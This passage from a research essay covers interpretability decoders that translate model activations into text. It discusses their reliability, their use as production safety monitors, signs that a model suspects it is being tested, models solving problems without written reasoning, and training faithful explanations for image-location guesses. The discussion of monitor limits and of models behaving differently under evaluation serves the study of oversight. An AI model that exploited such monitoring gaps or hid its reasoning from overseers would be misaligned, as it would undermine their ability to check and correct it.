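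Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, as were statements that recurred at several nearby tokens compared with those that appeared once. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking the resulting ideas by other methods.

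The researchers could check these statements against the text. They have no such record of what the model was considering, so it is unknown whether the same signs work for a statement like "the model suspects a test". For such statements they relied on indirect evidence. The descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic, even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

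A decoder's tendency to report themes could be a serious weakness with photographs. It might reliably report "a dry landscape in East Africa" but omit or invent the detail that decided the guess, such as a piece of the camera car. A decoder is itself a language model, so it may add details that usually go with a place, as Hays suspects vision-language models do when they explain their guesses.

Anthropic nevertheless uses such tools. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had turned from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving practical, and Anthropic runs production monitors that build on it. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The team changed its priorities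 partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A monitor can be useful even if it often produces made-up descriptions, because a false alarm only requires a further check. A description that may be wrong is less useful to someone who asks why a model chose Kenya as the location of a photograph, unless they can edit the photograph to test the description.

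### Extending the training to photographs

Turpin et al. and Guo et al. used only text. *Chart-RVR* comes closer to visual cues, because part of its reward depends on whether the model can reconstruct the table of data behind a chart. A correct table shows that the model read the chart accurately, but not that its answer came from the table's entries. This reward could therefore improve the description of an image without making the stated reasons more faithful.

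Researchers could adapt the method of Guo and colleagues fairly directly. They would remove one cue at a time from many photographs, record the model's guesses before and after, and train it to predict whether each guess would change. They would penalise the model if training shifted its guesses, then test it on new photographs and on kinds of cue left out of the training. Without those new kinds of cue, the model could do well by learning that number plates usually matter and clouds usually don't, which anyone could say without knowing how it had made a particular guess.

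The labels would be less reliable than in text, because editing an image to change one cue can disturb others. Training still worked on Qwen when up to 30% of the explanations were wrong, but those errors were random, while errors from image editing would often follow a pattern. For example, if removing the red soil also blurred the plants growing in it, the model would learn to attribute to the soil an effect that came partly from the plants.
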